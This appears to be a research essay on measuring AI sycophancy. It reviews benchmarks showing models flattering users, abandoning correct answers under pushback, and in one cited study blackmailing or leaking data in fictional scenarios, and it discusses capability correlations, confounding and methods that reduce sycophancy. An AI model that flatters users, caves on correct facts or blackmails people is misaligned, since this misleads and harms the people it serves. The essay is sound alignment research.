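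GPT-4o, three Llama models and two Mistral models all scored 0.83 or 0.84, although the smallest had 7 billion parameters and the largest Llama had 70 billion. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic, at 0.61. Cheng and colleagues concluded that social sycophancy does not depend on size and probably has more to do with post-training. They did not calculate a correlation with capability, and eight models would have been too few to estimate one precisely, but there is no sign in the scores that larger models do better.

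The later version of the benchmark, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tests whether a model is flattering people or just has unusual moral views. It takes real disputes from an internet forum, rewrites each one from the other party's side, and asks the model to judge both versions. On average, the eleven models told both parties that they were in the right in 48% of the disputes, which no moral view explains. The models also offered emotional validation in 72% of their replies to general requests for advice, compared with 22% for human respondents.

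Data on the newest models is thin. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) applied part of ELEPHANT to four of them, including ChatGPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 1,000 posts by people the forum had judged to be at fault. It compared the chatbot apps with the interface for software developers and found that the results differed. Four models are too few to show a trend with capability. The difference between app and developer interface also complicates calculating one, because a model may not have a single score.

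In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) gave 350 prompts to eight versions of Google's Gemini from three generations and had another model rate the replies for sycophancy from 1 (none) to 5. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.43, and the much more capable Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored 1.42. The generation between them, Gemini 2.5, was clearly worse, averaging 2.64 with no instruction to be honest, compared with 1.90 for Gemini 2.0. Replies were most sycophantic when users demanded praise for their intellect or abilities, with an average of 3.27.

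Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview rated the responses in this study, including its own, and scored as the least sycophantic of the eight models. Keough checked a sample with a model from another company and found that Gemini was the stricter rater, so bias toward its own responses probably does not explain its score. The prompts also mix factual errors and unethical plans with requests for praise, so the overall averages do not measure social sycophancy alone.

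### Ceilings, floors and wording

Some apparent effects of capability are due more to the test. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) showed six models 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, and asked whether each was genuine. The user then told the model it was wrong. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, gave up a correct answer in 18.0% of trials, compared with 13.0% for the less capable GPT-4.1.

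However, o3 had more correct answers to give up, because it was initially right on 73.5% of the reviews, compared with 56.0% for GPT-4.1. o3 gave up 24% of its correct answers, and GPT-4.1 gave up 23%. In the other two pairs of models, the one that reasons at length gave up correct answers less often even before this correction. The rates were 14.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 24.0% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and 19.5% for DeepSeek R1 and 27.5% for DeepSeek V3.

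Jittham attributes the o3 result instead to a ceiling effect in GPT-4.1, which called 92.5% of the reviews genuine before any pressure and so could hardly become more credulous. But across the six models, the correlation between initial credulity and giving way was only −0.16. The study's figures are also inconsistent. On a question with two possible answers, the switches reported for o3 should have lowered its accuracy by 11.5 points, but the study reports a drop of 7. The comparison of o3 with GPT-4.1 is weak evidence in either direction.

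Parikh's data contains a clearer ceiling effect. GPT-3.5 Turbo said yes to 91% of the neutral questions, so adding "right?" could not raise that figure by much, and raised it only to 95%. When the neutral question named both options, the model said yes only 56% of the time, and "right?" raised this to 85%. How sycophantic the model looks therefore depends heavily on how the neutral question is worded.

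Floor effects can also produce a negative correlation between capability and resistance to sycophancy, even if weaker models are no better at standing up to users. *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) gave models wrong hints on hard maths problems and found that stronger models followed the hints more. GPT-3.5 never followed them on these problems, but it did 24–32% of the time on easier ones. The paper's explanation is that a model needs some ability to build a plausible path to the wrong answer, and GPT-3.5 lacked it on the hard problems.

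A benchmark's wording can also change how models rank. In SycEval, the test of factual rebuttals on which Gemini was the most sycophantic model, the model answers a question and then faces objections at four levels of strength, from a bare "I think you are wrong" to a made-up citation. In another version, the objection comes before the model has answered. SycEval reported that these early objections cause more sycophancy, with a rate of 61.75% on maths problems, compared with 56.52% when the objection follows the answer.

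Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that besides the difference in timing, only the early objection names a specific alternative answer at the two weakest levels. They wrote a late objection that also names one and tested it on three small open models, in five combinations of model and question format. Naming an answer made the models follow the user 14 to 49 points more often. When both objections named an answer, the early one caused less sycophancy than the late one in three of the five combinations, the opposite of the original finding.

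The other problem they found is more serious for a correlation with capability. Benchmarks usually tell the model to keep its reply short so that a program can grade it. When Gupta and colleagues moved this instruction from the user's objection to the original question, Qwen2.5-3B gave way 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often, on the same 36 questions. A change that moves models in opposite directions can reorder them and so alter the correlation with capability. However, the instruction's wording also differed slightly between the two positions, and nobody has shown that the largest models are as sensitive to this change.

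Sycophancy in newer models seems to depend on the format of the conversation. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models on questions about images, using only those the models got right without pressure. When the user's wrong claim came with the question, the average rate of switching ranged from 17% for Gemini 3 Flash to 60% for Mistral Small 4. When the claim came after the model's first answer, Grok 4.2's rate fell from 37% to 11%, and it overtook Gemini as the most resistant model, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 40% to 51%.

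### The 2024 forecast for each type

For factual sycophancy, the forecast describes newer models fairly well. More capable models are usually better at keeping correct answers, at least when the user makes a plain claim. Much of this improvement comes from firmer knowledge, and the models can still give up correct answers when the user claims expertise. The +0.62 from BrokenMath and the −66.8% from 2024 come from different kinds of test, so they don't show that the correlation changed sign. Factual sycophancy might have had a positive correlation with capability in 2024 as well.

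Opinion tests are the closest to what Ren and colleagues measured, and on these tests the forecast has come true only for some phrasings. Newer models push back when a user asks for agreement with "right?", but nearly all still lean towards a preference the user simply states. Parikh's results don't separate capability from release date, so they don't provide a new correlation to replace the one from 2024.

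The evidence so far gives no reason to expect greater capability alone to reduce sycophancy in validation and personal advice. Small and large models scored about the same in 2025, and Google's best Gemini model scored about the same after two generations. These results cover only a few models, and a comparison of social sycophancy across many models from 2026 could change this conclusion.

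## Why the correlation does not show which methods move the score

Suppose a large study found that sycophancy in personal advice had a capability correlation of exactly zero. We would know that companies can't expect to reduce this type of sycophancy just by building more capable models, but not how training a model to be less sycophantic affects its capability. The argument against the sceptics depends on that effect, because its conclusion is about the work that improves the score rather than the score itself.

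### One model with and without the method

Let $A$ be a model's score on an alignment metric (higher is better), $C$ its capability score and $U$ its usefulness. The capability correlation takes one pair of scores from each finished model $i$:

$$\text{Capability correlation} = \text{corr}_i(C_i, A_i)$$

A method effect compares two versions of the same model. Write $A_i(1)$ for the score of model $i$ with the method and $A_i(0)$ for its score without. The method effect is then a set of three differences:

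$$\Delta A_i = A_i(1) - A_i(0), \qquad \Delta C_i = C_i(1) - C_i(0), \qquad \Delta U_i = U_i(1) - U_i(0)$$

A company usually builds only one version of a model, either with a given training method or without it. Opus 4.7, for example, had the relationship training, and there is no version without it for comparison. Even a table of hundreds of released models may therefore not show the effect of any method.

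The two quantities are also mathematically independent in a simple but important case. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation:

$$\text{corr}(C + \gamma,\; A + \alpha) = \text{corr}(C, A)$$

If every company adopts a method that adds $\gamma$ points of capability and $\alpha$ points of alignment to any model, the correlation does not change, whatever $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are.

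Something similar happened with calibration in the 2024 data. Ren and colleagues found that calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models, so post-training seems to have made calibration worse. But the correlation between calibration error and accuracy didn't change much, so anyone looking only at the correlations would have missed the increase in error.

### Two invented examples

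Here are three models before and after the same training method:

| Model | Capability before | Alignment before | Capability after | Alignment after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 65 | 60 | 85 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| C | 60 | 35 | 80 | 55 |

The method adds 20 points to both scores of every model. Now suppose a researcher finds all six versions on the market and calculates the correlation without knowing which ones had the training. Both scores average 60, and the products of the deviations from those averages are

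$$(-20)(5) + (-10)(-10) + (0)(-25) + (0)(25) + (10)(10) + (20)(-5) = 0$$

The Pearson correlation is exactly zero, and the rank correlation is only +0.12. This method made every model 20 points more capable, but by the reasoning in the sceptics' counterexample, work that improves the score is not capabilities work, because the score does not rise with capability.

The correlation is −1 among the three untrained versions and −1 among the three trained ones, and it disappears only when the two groups are mixed. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups vanishes or reverses when the groups are combined. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) reports a real case, from a test of whether the similarity between a model's representations of two languages predicts how well the model carries a skill (spotting names in text) from one language to the other.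 Higher similarity went with better transfer within each of three models, with correlations of +0.37, +0.51 and +0.60. Across all 396 results, the correlation was −0.18, because the model with the highest similarity figures also had the worst results overall.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude from a high correlation that a safety benchmark only measures capability. Suppose three models have capability and alignment scores of (40, 40), (50, 50) and (60, 60), so the correlation is +1. Now suppose a method adds 20 points to alignment alone, giving (40, 60), (50, 70) and (60, 80). The correlation among the trained models is still +1. Across all six versions it is +0.63, which is high enough to raise the same suspicion about the benchmark, even though the method did not improve capability.

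Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) give a real example in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They plotted how well image classifiers detect anomalies (inputs unlike their training data) against their ordinary accuracy. Among standard models the two rise together, but some methods improved anomaly detection without a matching gain in accuracy.

### Newer models have had more safety training

A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* raised a practical version of this problem. More capable models tend to be newer, and newer models have probably had more safety training, so a correlation between capability and safety may reflect how companies trained their models and be only weak evidence about the benchmark. The reader added that someone could artificially lower a correlation by choosing which models to include.

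Regression makes the objection precise. Let $T_i$ be 1 if model $i$ has had a certain safety training and 0 if it hasn't, and suppose that

$$A_i = a + b\,C_i + c\,T_i + e_i$$

Here $b$ is the change in alignment for each extra point of capability among models with the same training, and $c$ is the difference the training makes between models of equal capability. Now describe how the training is spread across models:

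$$T_i = d + f\,C_i + u_i$$

If more capable models are more likely to have had the training, $f$ is positive. A researcher who doesn't know $T$ can only relate $A$ to $C$. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

$$A_i = (a + cd) + (b + cf)\,C_i + (e_i + c\,u_i)$$

and so

$$\text{observed slope} = b + c \times f$$

The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the general version, which econometricians call the omitted variable bias formula.

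Suppose $b = -0.5$, $c = 20$ and $f = 0.025$, and two groups of models are ten capability points apart. The more capable group scores 5 points lower on alignment because of its capability. But the share of its models that have had the training is 25 percentage points higher, which raises its average score by $0.25 \times 20 = 5$ points. The observed slope is $-0.5 + 20 \times 0.025 = 0$, so the correlation is also zero, even though capability and the training both have sizable effects on the score.

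An $f$ of 0.025 isn't extreme, since six models spaced ten points apart, with only the top three trained, would give about 0.026. If the training raised the score by 40 points instead of 20, the observed slope would be +0.5, and capability would appear to improve alignment when it actually harms it.

The formula also accounts for the zero correlation across the six versions, where $b = -1.5$, $c = 50$ and $f = 0.03$, and $-1.5 + 50 \times 0.03 = 0$. The method raised alignment by only 20, but $c$ is 50 because it compares models of equal capability, such as the trained version of A, at (60, 85), and the untrained version of C, at (60, 35). The training also made A 20 points more capable, which in this example lowered alignment by 30, leaving a net gain of 20. So even a researcher who knows which models had the training and adjusts for capability will get the method's effect wrong if the method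 changes capability.

The objection implies that the −66.8% correlation Ren and colleagues found for sycophancy could understate or overstate the effect of capability. If the more capable models of 2024 had more training that reduced sycophancy, then $c \times f$ was positive, and the underlying trend was even more negative than the observed one. If they instead had more training that encouraged flattery, capability itself might not be the cause. The base models are some evidence against this second explanation, because they had no post-training and still showed almost the same correlation, although their pre-training data did differ.

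Newer models are also not reliably safer. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared nine models with their predecessors on the same 40 scenarios. The violation rate fell in five of the newer models and rose in four, and several of the changes were small enough to be noise. Release date therefore isn't a good substitute for knowing what training a model has had.

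The correlation Wang and colleagues found may depend on which models they sampled. They put models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Among 21 models, the more capable ones tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44. When the researchers expanded the sample to 40 models, the correlation was −0.16, but the uncertainty is large enough that the true correlation may not have changed. Within single companies, the correlation was positive in some and negative in others, and averaged −0.14. Models with similar capability scores also differed in safety depending on which company built them. We would expect this if companies' training choices affect safety separately from capability, but it doesn't show which choices matter.

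The same kind of confounding can occur within a single project. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods over many rounds. More complex methods scored better, mainly because later methods were both more complex and better scoring. Among methods from the same stage of a run, the relationship weakened or reversed.

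### What a correlation within one class of models can show

Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the 2024 study, replied to the reader and agreed that the correlations aren't causal. They depend on the capability tests and the models. He defended them as a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will remain as models grow.

Khoja also thought the calculation makes most sense within a class of models built with the same mix of techniques, or even within one family. An earlier draft of the paper emphasized this more. The team had expected clear differences between base and chat models, but found smaller and less consistent ones.

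This advice makes sense under the formula. If every model in the class has had the same training, $T$ doesn't vary, the term $c \times f$ drops out, and the observed slope is $b$. Restricting the sample therefore gives a cleaner answer about capability, but a researcher can't learn what a training method does from models that have all had it. It also leaves few models to work with. In the sample from Wang and colleagues, only six companies had at least four models each.

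### A successful fix can create a correlation

In their 2024 study, Ren and colleagues recommend safety benchmarks that have low correlations with capability, but they also say that a good safety technique should "entangle" safety with scale. Researchers can then stop working on a problem once ordinary progress takes care of it. For example, if companies adopt a technique that makes models harder to manipulate as they become more capable, people working on manipulation can move on to something else.

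For instance, suppose three models with capability scores of 40, 50 and 60 have alignment scores of 50, 47 and 50, so the correlation is zero. A new technique relies on the model's own reasoning, so it helps capable models more, adding 5, 15 and 25 points. The alignment scores become 55, 62 and 75, and the correlation rises to +0.99. A researcher who later sees only the +0.99 might dismiss the benchmark as a capability test, even though the technique's success produced that correlation.

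A technique that helps all models equally can have a similar effect while it spreads. If companies apply it first to their newest and most capable models, $f$ is positive and the observed slope rises. The reader on the forum gave the example of unlearning, training that removes particular knowledge from a model. Tests of knowledge useful for building weapons had correlations between −81% and −88% in 2024, but the reader pointed out that they would start to show a positive correlation if companies applied unlearning to their best models.

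This second kind of correlation may not last. Once every model in the comparison has received the technique, $f$ is zero again and the slope returns to $b$. In the example with $b = -0.5$, the observed slope would go from 0 back to −0.5 just as the fix reached every model, which would look like a setback on a chart of correlations over time.

### Differential progress and the four combinations

A benchmark can have a positive capability correlation or not, and a method that improves the score can raise capability or leave it alone. All four combinations are possible:

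| | The method also raises capability | The method leaves capability unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| **Capable models tend to score better** | Building a larger model, which also raises its TruthfulQA score | Improving anomaly detection in an image classifier without raising its accuracy |
| **Capable models do not tend to score better** | The invented method that adds 20 points to both scores | Training that makes a model flatter people less and changes nothing else |

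We find a score's row by comparing different models, and its column by comparing versions of one model. The unstated premise in the argument about sycophancy is that every score in the bottom row belongs in the right-hand column.

The capability correlation still has a use, because it helps to answer what would have happened by default. We need to know that to judge differential progress, which Hendrycks and Mazeika already called for in 2022. They compare a model that improves only on a safety metric with one that also improves in general capability, and call the extra capability a "capabilities externality". With $s$ for the change in alignment that normally comes with one extra point of capability, we can write

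$$\text{Differential progress} = \Delta A - s \times \Delta C$$

A method that adds 20 points to both scores can make a lot of differential progress or none, depending on how the scores were related beforehand. If the models started at (40, 40), (50, 50) and (60, 60), $s$ is 1 and differential progress is $20 - 1 \times 20 = 0$, because the alignment score rose only as much as would be expected from the gain in capability. If they started at (40, 65), (50, 50) and (60, 35), $s$ is −1.5 and differential progress is $20 + 1.5 \times 20 = 50$, because the alignment score rose by 20 points when it would have been expected to fall by 30.

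So a method can advance capabilities and still be real progress on safety. A differential progress of 50 should reassure someone who suspected that the safety gains were fake, but not someone who objects to safety researchers making models more capable at all. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that more cautious researchers also check that their method has little effect on general capability.

The weak point of the formula is $s$, because a slope taken from released models has all the problems described above. It is better to measure the default directly by training a model for capability alone.

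### A measurement protocol

A researcher who wants to know what a method does can proceed as follows:

1. Start every version from the same base model.
2. Train one version for capability only, with the same amount of training as the others.
3. Train the full version, and then further versions that each leave out one component.
4. Report the changes in the alignment metric, capability and usefulness as three separate numbers.

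Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) did most of this in *Beyond Task Completion* for a computer-use agent, a model that operates a computer by viewing the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on up to three kinds of example: 2,199 of ordinary tasks done well; 460 in which the agent notices a hazard, such as a fake website, and finishes the task safely; and 81 in which it refuses. They measured capability as the share of ordinary tasks completed and safety as the share of risky scenarios in which the agent avoided causing the harm. All the trained versions below had the same number of training steps.

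| Training examples | Tasks completed (%) | Harm avoided (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.80 | 5.00 |
| Ordinary tasks only | 49.03 | 6.70 |
| Ordinary tasks and hazards | 53.19 | 13.00 |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.48 | 67.70 |
| Ordinary tasks and more refusals | 43.21 | 66.70 |
| All three kinds | 49.72 | 66.30 |

The capability-only version, trained on ordinary tasks, gained 7.23 points in capability but only 1.70 in safety, so improving capability did not by itself bring a similar gain in safety.

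This method's column in the two-by-two table depends on the baseline. Compared with the base model, the full training raised task completion by 7.92 points and harm avoidance by 61.30, so it looks like a method that improves both. Compared with the capability-only version, the changes are 0.69 and 59.60. The safety examples barely changed capability, and nearly all of the task-completion gain came from the ordinary tasks.

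Removing one component at a time shows where the safety gain came from. Harm avoidance drops from 66.30% to 13.00% without the 81 refusals and rises slightly without the hazard examples. But when Kang and colleagues replaced the hazard examples with more refusals, task completion fell to 43.21%, so the hazard examples seem to keep the agent from becoming too cautious to complete tasks. A component's effect also depends on which others are included. Adding hazard examples raised task completion by 4.16 points when the refusals were absent, but by 1.24 points when they were present.

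Comparing finished models does not reveal that 81 examples could make such a difference. Kang and colleagues also tested ten other models on the same two measures. Across these and the base model, the rank correlation between tasks completed and harm avoided is +0.36, which is low by the 40% convention and very uncertain with eleven models.

In the study, an agent that fails at a harmful task counts as having avoided the harm, which makes the safety score hard to interpret. The study also doesn't measure usefulness, so we don't know whether customers would prefer the safer agent to the capability-only one. This omission would be serious for sycophancy, since people may enjoy being flattered. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes a related recommendation, to define changes in capability and changes in behaviour independently when following a panel of models over time.

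Reporting each change as a number, and not just as a pass or fail, also matters. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, maths or instruction-following. But their tests had only 200 to 300 questions each, so a method could pass unless a score dropped by roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods passed, yet instruction-following scores fell with all ten, and with five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be noise, but if the methods had no effect and the results were independent, the chance of ten drops out of ten would be about one in a thousand. The true chance is higher because some of the results share a base model. Chen and colleagues say their check rules out a collapse but doesn't certify that capability is unchanged.

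Their work also shows why the final measurement should use a test that wasn't used to choose the method. The winner for each problem was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. They therefore tested the chosen methods on separate simulated conversations.

Finally, the order of training can change the result. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained agents for safety, for helpfulness, or for one after the other. It used the helpfulness-only version as the baseline and asked how much of the safety gain survives later helpfulness training:

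$$\text{Persistence} = \frac{\text{Safety}(\text{safety, then helpfulness}) - \text{Safety}(\text{helpfulness only})}{\text{Safety}(\text{safety only}) - \text{Safety}(\text{helpfulness only})}$$

When safety training came first, most of the safety gain survived the helpfulness training that followed. In the reverse order, safety training wiped out nearly all of the earlier gain in helpfulness. A researcher who tested only that order would conclude that safety training greatly reduces helpfulness. Kang and colleagues also trained for safety first, and got a similar result to the first order. When they gave their finished agent further training on ordinary tasks, task completion rose from 49.72% to 54.17% and harm avoidance fell by only 2 points.

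### Why researchers often skip the comparison

Holding the model constant is an old idea and normal practice in some fields, but Ren and colleagues think the norm is too weak to prevent safetywashing. Their example is research on image classifiers that have to cope with blurred or noisy pictures. Early work proposed metrics that controlled for a classifier's general accuracy, but later work drifted towards tests that reward accuracy. When using a better model is the easiest way to improve a popular metric, researchers will be tempted to do so.

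Their solution is to build the control into the benchmark. Calibration error, for example, leaves out the part of the Brier score that depends on accuracy. This makes it harder to pass off a bigger model as a safer one. But it can't replace the comparison, because a benchmark with zero correlation can still reward a method that raises capability, as in the six invented versions.

Cost is another obstacle. To apply the protocol to its best model, a company would have to train that model several times, and it could sell only one of the results. It could run the comparison on a smaller model first. Chen and colleagues found that the safety gains from their methods carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, which is encouraging, but a company's best model may be much more than 4.7 times as large as its test model.

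### The driver is not in the numbers

If two companies apply the same training to the same base model, one because of bad press and the other out of concern for its users, then $\Delta A$, $\Delta C$ and $\Delta U$ are the same for both, and so is the benchmark's capability correlation.

The method effect influences which safety techniques companies are willing to use. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) points out that developers are more likely to adopt a technique with a low "safety tax", meaning that it is easy to implement and reduces capability only a little. Released models therefore mostly use low-tax techniques, so studying them makes the safety tax look lower than it would if companies had also adopted the high-tax ones.

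A training method that reduces sycophancy and makes customers happier would appeal to a company with any motive. Cases in which the three changes conflict are more informative. If a company ships a less sycophantic model knowing that customers like it less, short-term revenue probably wasn't the reason. It could still have acted out of concern for its users, fear of lawsuits or a belief that flattery would eventually drive customers away. To find out which, we have to look at what the company knew when it decided and what it gave up.

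## Training methods that change sycophancy and their effect on capability

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that people like being agreed with, so a model trained on their preferences learns to agree. If this were the only cause, a company could fix sycophancy by changing only its preference data.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this explanation by measuring sycophancy after each stage of training. Few developers release a copy of their model from every stage, so they used three small open models: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). All three went through pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and preference training. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 then went through a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which developers use to improve reasoning.

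### Sycophancy at each stage

The scores below are percentages, and higher scores mean more sycophancy. The factual scores come from SycEval and count correct answers that the model gave up. In the opinion test, the user describes their beliefs and then asks for the model's view, so 50% is neutral. The social scores are averages of four measures from ELEPHANT.

| Test | Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
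|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Factual | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Factual | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
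| Social | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

After supervised fine-tuning, every model already scored at least 92% as high as it did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average, lowered it in four others, and left one unchanged. Across all nine rows, the score rose by about 0.3 points on average.

The fine-tuned models differ much more from the base models, with social sycophancy 27 to 35 points higher and factual sycophancy 8 to 18 points lower. In SmolLM3, however, the factual improvement came from an extra stage between pre-training and fine-tuning, after which the model gave up correct answers only 24.5% of the time. Fine-tuning more than doubled that rate, though it stayed below the base model's.

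The largest change after fine-tuning came during OLMo 3's reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, when its opinion sycophancy rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. Its factual sycophancy also rose by 4.1 points, but its social sycophancy fell slightly. None of Tülu 3's scores moved by more than 1.5 points at the same stage, though its opinion sycophancy was already at 92.0% and had little room to rise. This might be a case of capability training making a model more sycophantic, but the evidence is one clear rise in one model.

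These comparisons within one model still do not fully meet the measurement protocol. No second version of OLMo 3 was given the same amount of some other training instead, and Yang and colleagues did not report general capability scores for each stage, so the table gives $\Delta A$ without $\Delta C$.

Preference training could also cause sycophancy indirectly. Much of the fine-tuning data consists of responses from leading commercial models, which had preference training themselves, so the small models may have learned sycophancy by imitating them. Yang and colleagues could not test this because the companies don't publish how they train their models.

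### Fine-tuning on synthetic data

If a model picks up sycophancy from its fine-tuning data, different data might remove it. Jerry Wei and colleagues tried this in 2023 by adding a randomly chosen user opinion to each example from public language tasks with known answers. The opinion carries no information about the right answer, so a model trained on many such examples should learn to ignore it. They left out questions that the model couldn't answer even without the opinion and mixed the rest with ordinary instruction data.

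O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *A Few Bad Neurons* that this training substantially reduced sycophancy on new prompts in the original study. They also reran the method on two of Google's Gemma 2 models as a baseline for their own method. On questions about AI language research, the 2-billion-parameter model sided with the user 91.26% of the time before the training and 49.25% after it. The 9-billion-parameter model's rate went from 98.59% to 98.60%.

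A rerun by people with a competing method isn't the best test of the original, and a result this close to zero could mean something went wrong in the setup. Still, a fix that works on one model may not carry over even to a larger model from the same family.

### Changing a few neurons

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every parameter in a model, including the ones it needs for arithmetic or French. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to change only the neurons most closely connected with sycophancy:

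1. They generated pairs of sycophantic and non-sycophantic responses to the same questions.
2. They passed the model's internal activity through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activity as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given text.
3. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict sycophancy from those features.
4. They translated the probe's weights back into neurons and selected those with the largest weights, about 3% of the neurons in the layers they considered.
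5. They froze everything else and trained those neurons on non-sycophantic responses.

The training minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{model}} + \alpha D_{KL} + \beta H(p)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}}$ is the usual error in predicting the desired response, $D_{KL}$ measures how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the original model, and $H(p)$ measures how spread out its predictions are. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of the last two terms. The $D_{KL}$ term is there to hold the rest of the model's behaviour in place.

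The table compares this with the synthetic data method and with supervised pinpoint tuning, an earlier method that trains only 48 of a model's attention heads (the components that move information between words). The figures are the percentage of answers that agreed with the user.

| Method | 2B: AI research | 2B: philosophy | 2B: politics | 9B: AI research | 9B: philosophy | 9B: politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
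| No extra training | 91.26 | 90.35 | 50.22 | 98.59 | 98.71 | 74.20 |
| Synthetic data | 49.25 | 79.65 | 49.14 | 98.60 | 98.73 | 74.59 |
| Pinpoint tuning | 89.81 | 90.41 | 50.12 | 98.69 | 99.34 | 73.95 |
| Selected neurons | 50.00 | 50.15 | 79.60 | 83.36 | 60.81 | 86.13 |

Tuning the selected 3% of neurons greatly reduced sycophancy about AI research and philosophy but increased it about politics, by 29 points in the smaller model and 12 in the larger. The paper's text lists politics among the tests that improved, but its table shows the increase. On a separate set of tests, the tuned models copied the user's position less but were slightly more likely to accept delusional statements.

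O'Brien and colleagues did not test the models' general capability, so the study does not show how training affected it. This makes the best results harder to interpret. On a test with two options, a model that ignores the user's opinion scores about 50%, but so does a model that answers at random. The smaller model had not begun answering everything at random, because that would have put its politics score near 50% too. But a milder loss of ability could easily go unnoticed, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that training so few neurons can make a model forget other things.

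They say that pinpoint tuning preserved general capabilities in the original study. But in their own rerun, it hardly changed the scores on the three opinion tests, and a method with so little effect would be expected to preserve capability.

### Steering the model's internal activity

Steering leaves the parameters alone and changes the model's activity while it is writing. Yang and colleagues used a common version of it. For each of 450 opinion questions, they recorded the activity at one layer when the answer agreed with the user, $a(p_i, c_i^+)$, and when it disagreed, $a(p_i, c_i^-)$. The average difference is a direction associated with sycophancy:

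$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a(p_i, c_i^{+}) - a(p_i, c_i^{-})\right]$$

Adding a multiple of $v$ to the activity at that layer should make the model more sycophantic, and subtracting it should make the model less so.

The test used 20 prompts from users with plausible but mistaken beliefs, and another model scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100. Subtracting the direction lowered the score from 27.2 to 16.2 for OLMo 3, from 23.0 to 16.8 for SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 16.2 for Tülu 3. With so few prompts, only the drop for OLMo 3 is clearly larger than the noise. Adding the direction changed the other two models' scores much more, raising them by 26.5 and 20.2 points, so it seems easier to make these models more sycophantic than less.

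Yang and colleagues also measured how coherent the steered replies were. Coherence changed by between −3.0 and +0.2 points out of 100, which suggests that the steering had no drastic effect. But this score doesn't measure capability, because a coherent reply can still contain a wrong sum.

Constant steering also affects replies that have nothing wrong with them. A method called MONICA is meant to avoid this. It calculates a running sycophancy score from the model's activity and steers only when the score passes a threshold, according to *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026).

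How well this works depends on how reliably one can detect sycophancy as it happens. Duszenko studied four small reasoning models and looked for the sentences in their written reasoning that committed them to a user's wrong suggestion. He cut the reasoning off before and after each sentence and had the model finish it 20 times from each point. He counted a sentence as a "sycophantic anchor" if it lowered the share of correct answers by at least 50 percentage points.

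Probes could distinguish these anchors from neutral sentences with a balanced accuracy of 73% to 78%. But anchors might be rare in practice, in which case most flags would be false. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 sentences are anchors and the probe classifies about 75% of each kind correctly. It would flag about 38 anchors and 238 neutral sentences. A system that steered at every flag would mostly interfere with sound reasoning, so it would need a capability test as much as constant steering does.

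### Changing the data or the judge

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy by measuring how strongly each training example activated their sycophancy direction. Fine-tuning and preference examples had similar average scores in two of the three model families, and preference examples scored somewhat higher in OLMo 3. But fine-tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples, and in every family the four highest-scoring datasets came from fine-tuning. Datasets built around invented personas tended to score high, as did text with words like "pleased" and "glad".

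They conclude that companies should start reducing sycophancy when selecting this data. The suggestion is sensible, but they didn't train a model without the high-scoring datasets. Developers presumably included those datasets for a reason, and we don't know what a model would lose without them.

The preference data also favors agreement somewhat. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, graded responses in three large collections of human choices. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. It was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

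The collections differ most when users make false claims about moral or personal questions. In those cases, the gap was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. A company might therefore reduce sycophancy by choosing where its preference data comes from. The Meta researchers didn't train models on the different collections, so the size of that effect is unknown.

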